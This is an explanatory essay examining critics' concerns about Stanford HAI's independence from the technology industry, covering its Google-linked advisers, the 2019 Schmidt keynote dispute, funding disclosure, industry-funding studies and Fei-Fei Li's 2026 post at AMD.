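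The sentence that started the argument is no longer on Stanford HAI's About page. The institute now promises there that shaping AI for humanity "cannot mean shaping it for one region or one worldview". This commitment concerns its work and partnerships, so it would be harder to check by looking at a page of photographs.

Outsiders still have to count the women among the institute's faculty leaders themselves. In late 2026, the institute's directory, *People of HAI*, lists 12 faculty associate directors. Going by names and public profiles, four are women, compared with one of the original six. The directory also gives the title to three men outside that list, and including them lowers the share of women to 27%.

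## Did ties to the technology industry threaten its independence?

Critics of HAI's closeness to the technology industry made three complaints. The first was a conflict of interest, because people whose businesses depended on AI were advising and funding an institute that studied AI's harms. The second was that HAI gave executives a platform with a university's name on it. The third was that an institute founded on AI may find it hard to conclude that people would be better off without AI. Answering one complaint may not answer the others. Publishing every donation, for example, would help with the conflict of interest but wouldn't stop HAI from giving executives a platform.

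### Advisers from Google

Five of the 17 members of HAI's first advisory council had helped run Google or its parent company, Alphabet. Eric Schmidt had been Google's chief executive, Jeff Dean led its AI research, Marissa Mayer had run its search products, and Ram Shriram was a founding board member. The launch announcement listed John Hennessy's affiliation as Stanford, but he was also Alphabet's chairman, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI Conference draws criticism for inviting former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2019). Stanford HAI tells donors that corporations, as well as individuals and foundations, gave "deep engagement and generous support" when the institute was conceived and launched.

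None of this shows that anyone on the council behaved badly. The worry is that the people helping HAI raise money would lose out if it one day found that some profitable use of AI does more harm than good.

Three days after the launch, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies data ethics at the University of Washington, shared a harsher version of this complaint on Twitter. She quoted a passage, which Packt Hub reproduced, describing the launch speakers and HAI's staff as "the people who created the problems we face". The passage credited journalists, tech workers who organized, and the affected communities with exposing those problems. Blaming all the speakers and staff is unfair, since the speakers included critics such as Kate Crawford and many of HAI's professors had never built a product. But if outsiders had found most of the harms so far, an institute run by insiders could easily be slow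 to find new ones.

### An "AI-centered" institute?

Ali Alkhatib, then a doctoral student in Stanford's human-computer interaction group, went further in an essay he wrote the week after the launch. James Landay, a professor in the same group and one of HAI's associate directors, had written a post for the launch describing an office that senses when a worker slouches or tires and changes the surroundings to keep that person alert. Alkhatib imagined an employer using the same office to disrupt workers' melatonin with blue light and get more effort out of them. He argued that a delivery driver whose employer already tracks every stop has good reason to fear such a room, even if a professor might enjoy it.

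Alkhatib also noted that Landay had praised Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the computer mouse, hyperlinks and video conferencing without mentioning that the Defense Department had funded Engelbart's institute. He thought computer scientists often forgot how readily they shaped their work to suit powerful funders. Anthropologists had made the same mistake when they helped American intelligence during the Second World War, when the cause was plainly good, and carried on into the Cold War. It took them more than a decade to see that coups and covert operations were morally different from fighting the Nazis. In Alkhatib's view, companies now had the influence over computer science that governments once had over anthropology, and the people whose data researchers used had almost no say.

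This led Alkhatib to object to HAI itself. He argued that human-centered design starts with people and their problem, then looks for a solution that suits them, which may not involve AI. An institute for AI has already chosen the solution, so it will always look for reasons to keep developing and using AI. Alkhatib called such an institute AI-centered. He wanted to stop assuming that AI was necessary, not to exclude it from society.

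He therefore argued that if people from marginalized groups had turned HAI down, its leaders should ask them why and listen. He also wanted HAI to reconsider the appointment of any leader with a vested interest in the spread of AI, ask what each donor expected to gain, and refuse or return money from organizations whose existence depends on AI's expansion. He did not accept the defense that other institutions take such money too. Until HAI changed, he wanted outsiders to deny it any authority on the ethics of AI, because he thought its success would draw money and influence away from projects that did start with people.

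AI was going to reach hospitals and offices whether or not Stanford had an institute, and judging it takes people who understand it. Studying AI also does not commit a researcher to promoting it, but this defends HAI only if the institute is free to reach conclusions its funders would dislike. Tobacco-control researchers study tobacco without being accused of siding with cigarettes, but they generally refuse the industry's money, and HAI's mission was to *advance* AI research.

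HAI does screen its projects. In October 2019 Etchemendy wrote that it funded applications of AI only if they aimed, directly or indirectly, to improve human wellbeing. According to Stanford HAI, in 2021 it began piloting an Ethics and Society Review, which requires grant applicants to explain how their work might harm society and what they would do about it. Both checks can stop or improve a bad AI project, but neither compares AI with other remedies. Someone trying to reduce hospital infections would consider more sinks or more nurses as well as the system for spotting clinicians who fail to wash their hands, but a grant for AI research pays only for the AI.

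Most of HAI's original advisers came from investment or technology, and a strict reading of Alkhatib's rule on money could have cost HAI the Hoffman-Yee grants. Under the rule, HAI would have been smaller and would have relied more on foundations and the government.

### The Schmidt keynote

The complaint about HAI's platform became a public dispute in September 2019, after HAI invited Schmidt to give a keynote at its fall conference on AI ethics, policy and governance. Jack Poulson, a former Stanford mathematics professor, wrote an open letter against the invitation, and more than 40 people co-signed it. Poulson had resigned from a research job at Google after reports that the company was building a censored search engine for China. His letter accused Schmidt of abetting the censorship of human rights information in China and of failing to hold a senior Google executive accountable for verified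 claims of sexual harassment.

HAI let the invitation stand and said that withdrawing it would be "anathema to the purpose of the conference". Rob Reich, an associate director of HAI who co-hosted the event, replied to Poulson personally and urged him to come and challenge Schmidt on the record. Reich also pointed out that Schmidt would be in conversation with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wanted stronger regulation of technology companies.

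Poulson replied that he was not trying to keep Schmidt away. He objected to the keynote because it raised Schmidt above his academic critics. He suggested a roundtable instead, arguing that people with little power could challenge the powerful far more easily there than by queuing to question a keynote speaker. Reich answered that inviting Schmidt did not endorse his views, and that HAI was lending Schmidt no more prestige than it was lending Poulson. Reich was right that an invitation is not an endorsement, but his claim about prestige is hard to accept. HAI had offered the stage to Schmidt, who also sat on its advisory council, while offering Poulson a chance to ask a question from the floor.

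The two sides also presented different evidence about when HAI had invited critics of the industry. In Poulson's screenshot from the time of his letter, the site's list of upcoming events named four keynote speakers. They were Schaake and three current or former technology executives, Schmidt, Reid Hoffman and DJ Patil. HAI later added Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the artist Stephanie Dinkins. Etchemendy told The Stanford Daily that HAI had invited both before the letter and listed speakers only once they confirmed. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director, supplied a copy of the conference page from August 9 that already named Buolamwini. The screenshot and the copy show different pages, so both can be genuine. They suggest that Poulson's letter did not prompt Buolamwini's invitation, but only Etchemendy's statement supports the same conclusion about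 Dinkins.

Poulson called the new list a "marked improvement" but still feared that Stanford was creating a forum "entirely controlled by Silicon Valley executives" that the public would accept as impartial in debates about regulation. Etchemendy answered that Poulson had given no concrete evidence that HAI favored the industry's account. "Entirely controlled" was an exaggeration, given the other speakers.

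The conference went ahead on October 28 at the Hoover Institution, a policy center at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Stewarding AI in the Age of Big Tech* (2019) describes a disagreement on stage. Schmidt predicted that medical AI would save or help millions of people within five to ten years. He also argued that new algorithms needed less data, so the largest companies' huge stores of data might become less valuable. That argument served the interests of Alphabet, which faced complaints that its data gave it too much market power. Schaake said that technology companies had largely "failed" to regulate themselves and that trade secrets could not shield them from oversight forever. HAI's article gives her more space than Schmidt and expresses doubt that his examples of openness would quiet demands for regulation.

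Etchemendy, however, questioned Schaake about the risk of legislating too early and criticized San Francisco's ban on city agencies using facial recognition as too blunt. Later that day Hoffman also defended the technology, giving the example of finding a bioterrorist in an airport. The conference gave the industry's critics a prominent place, but on facial recognition HAI's co-director and the chairman of its council both took the side that suited companies selling the technology.

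### Which safeguards could an outsider check?

Etchemendy published his essay on independence on October 10, between Poulson's letter and the conference. He welcomed scrutiny, "even when it identifies our own shortcomings", and announced that HAI had put a values statement and a fundraising policy on its website. He wrote that HAI maintained "complete intellectual and operational independence". He also argued that technology companies would have the most direct influence on how AI affected people, so HAI had to represent their perspective fairly alongside their critics'.

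The fundraising policy rules out donations, or conditions on them, that "might compromise the independence, accuracy, or autonomy of our work". It also bars conditions that would restrain what researchers say. Reich cited these terms in 2024 in reply to questions for Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*. The terms are sensible, but HAI itself judges what "might compromise" its work. Alkhatib had asked for companies to be excluded if they had a stake in the results, and the terms do not require that.

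| Commitment | What an outsider would need to see | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| HAI does not depend on one source of money | Income from each donor, or at least each type of donor | No, only broad categories |
| Outsiders do not set the research agenda | Agreements with donors and corporate members | Only general terms for corporate members |
| Gifts carry no compromising conditions | Gift agreements | No |
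| AI applications aim to improve wellbeing | Descriptions of funded projects | Yes, for many grants |
| Industry and its critics both get a hearing | Conference programs | Yes |

Outsiders can't check HAI's commitments about money. In October 2020 Matthew Frank, a student columnist for Stanford Politics, complained that HAI claimed to be transparent but did not publish its exact funding sources or the amounts companies gave. HAI's annual reports have since given its total income but not those details. This is partly because of the university, which told The Stanford Review that its longstanding practice is not to disclose donors' names or gift details without their permission. HAI could still ask donors for that permission as a condition of giving.

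The promise about the research agenda has also become harder to interpret since HAI began letting corporate affiliates put part of their fees toward their own priorities. Stanford's rules keep affiliates from dictating results, but this arrangement can make some topics easier to fund than others.

### What do counts of industry funding show?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) provides the most detailed figures on Stanford's ties to industry. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies' funding of them. The tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of that research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry could therefore distort a field without falsifying anything, by paying scientists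 to study other subjects.

To see how far technology companies could do the same, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for any award or grant they had ever received from any of 14 large technology companies. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social impact between January 2015 and April 2020.

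| Computer science professors | Funded by Big Tech | Not funded | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, four universities | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| With an AI ethics paper, four universities | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| All, Stanford | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| With an AI ethics paper, Stanford | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Among ethics researchers whose funding was known, 58% had received money from these companies. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships, the figure rose to 97%, or 32 of 33 people. All nine Stanford ethics researchers with a known history had such a tie. Google had funded ten Stanford computer scientists, and Microsoft had funded nine.

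Depending on the unknown cases, the share of Stanford's computer scientists with direct funding was anywhere from 33% to 74%. The known cases may also overstate the share, because professors are more likely to list an award than to state that they never had one. The figure for professors working on AI in general was also 58%, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists.

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that money and repeated contact can shape which questions researchers ask, even if no one intends it. They did not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they did not test whether funded professors reached conclusions more favorable to the industry than unfunded ones did. The study is at best indirect evidence about HAI. It does not identify who belonged to HAI, and it covers computer science departments, whereas HAI also drew on law, medicine and the humanities.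 It does show that HAI would have had trouble finding many technical experts on AI ethics at Stanford who had no ties to the industry.

A tie is also a poor predictor of someone's opinions. Mohamed Abdalla interned at Google, so he would count as tied by his own wider definition. The Tech Transparency Project found that 15 of the 22 academics at a congressional roundtable in 2024 had links to large technology companies. Its list included Li, Reich and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose lab at HAI had support from Google and from Schmidt's investment fund. But it also included Kristian Lum and Rediet Abebe, who commented to the Guardian in 2019 about HAI's faculty page. Sarah Myers West was on the list too, although her organization, the AI Now Institute, had stopped taking Big Tech money and become increasingly critical of the industry.

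### Work that helped or embarrassed funders

A better test of HAI's independence is whether it has published findings its funders would dislike. In 2023 its Center for Research on Foundation Models created the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. In the first edition Amazon, whose cloud division was a founding corporate member of HAI, came last of ten companies with 12 points out of 100. Google scored 40. IBM, another founding member, came first in the 2025 edition with 95, so the rankings show no obvious favoritism toward founding members.

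The index is good evidence that HAI's researchers can embarrass a company that pays the institute. It is weaker evidence of HAI's independence overall, because asking companies to disclose more is a mild demand. A finding that hospitals or police forces should stop buying a certain kind of AI would cost the industry more. The tobacco history is a reason to look for topics that HAI has avoided as well as results it has softened.

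In HAI's best-known policy proposal, Li and Etchemendy called in 2019 for the US government to invest at least $120 billion in AI over ten years, including a national research cloud to give academics data and computing power. Such a cloud could reduce researchers' dependence on companies, a dependence that Abdalla and Abdalla consider a serious problem. But if the government rented the computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, much of the money for the cloud would go to companies with ties to HAI.

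HAI's fellows have criticized the industry in public. Schaake was already HAI's international policy fellow when she debated Schmidt. In 2026 Angèle Christin, a communication professor and HAI senior fellow, signed *Stanford, are you awake?*, a statement by Critical AI, a group based at the university. The signers argue that money from AI labs, large technology companies and effective altruist groups is co-opting the discussion of AI and drawing attention away from harms such as surveillance and hidden labor. Christin's signature suggests that a senior fellow can say this openly, though a junior researcher who depends on HAI's grants might feel less free to do so.

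### Li's post at AMD

In 2019 the executives around HAI were advisers and its co-directors worked at Stanford, but that separation has since become less clear. In 2024 Li co-founded World Labs to build "world models", AI systems that learn how objects move in three-dimensional space. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock on September 28, 2026, according to *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had been an early investor in World Labs. AMD announced on November 16 that the deal had closed, and Li is now its executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to Su, according to *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026).

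Li has kept her positions at Stanford, including council co-chair and adviser to the university's president, according to Stanford HAI. AMD does not appear in the list of leaders on the institute's About page.

Li no longer runs the institute, and the council is not supposed to decide what HAI studies. Still, her conflict of interest is more specific than the one critics saw in 2019. AMD makes chips that train and run AI models, and since the 2026 merger HAI has had its own supercomputer, Marlowe, which uses chips of this kind. AMD's main rival, Nvidia, was due to present its tools to Marlowe's users on December 2. If Stanford expands the machine, it may have to choose between the two suppliers. An AMD executive would then be helping to lead the council that finds resources for HAI and advises the president on AI. HAI could address this fairly easily by publishing a rule that keeps Li out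 of any decision involving AMD or its competitors.

Li's influence on public debate is harder to separate from her job. While she was at Google Cloud in 2018, she supported a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage but urged colleagues to avoid "any mention or implication of AI" when they announced it. She said at the time that working on weaponized AI was deeply against her principles. Gioino reports that in a podcast released on December 1, 2026, Li called it unrealistic to expect militaries not to use AI and declined to say whether technology companies should work with them. That may be her considered view, but people who hear her speak about AI policy as HAI's founding director now also have to consider that she is an executive at a company that sells the hardware.
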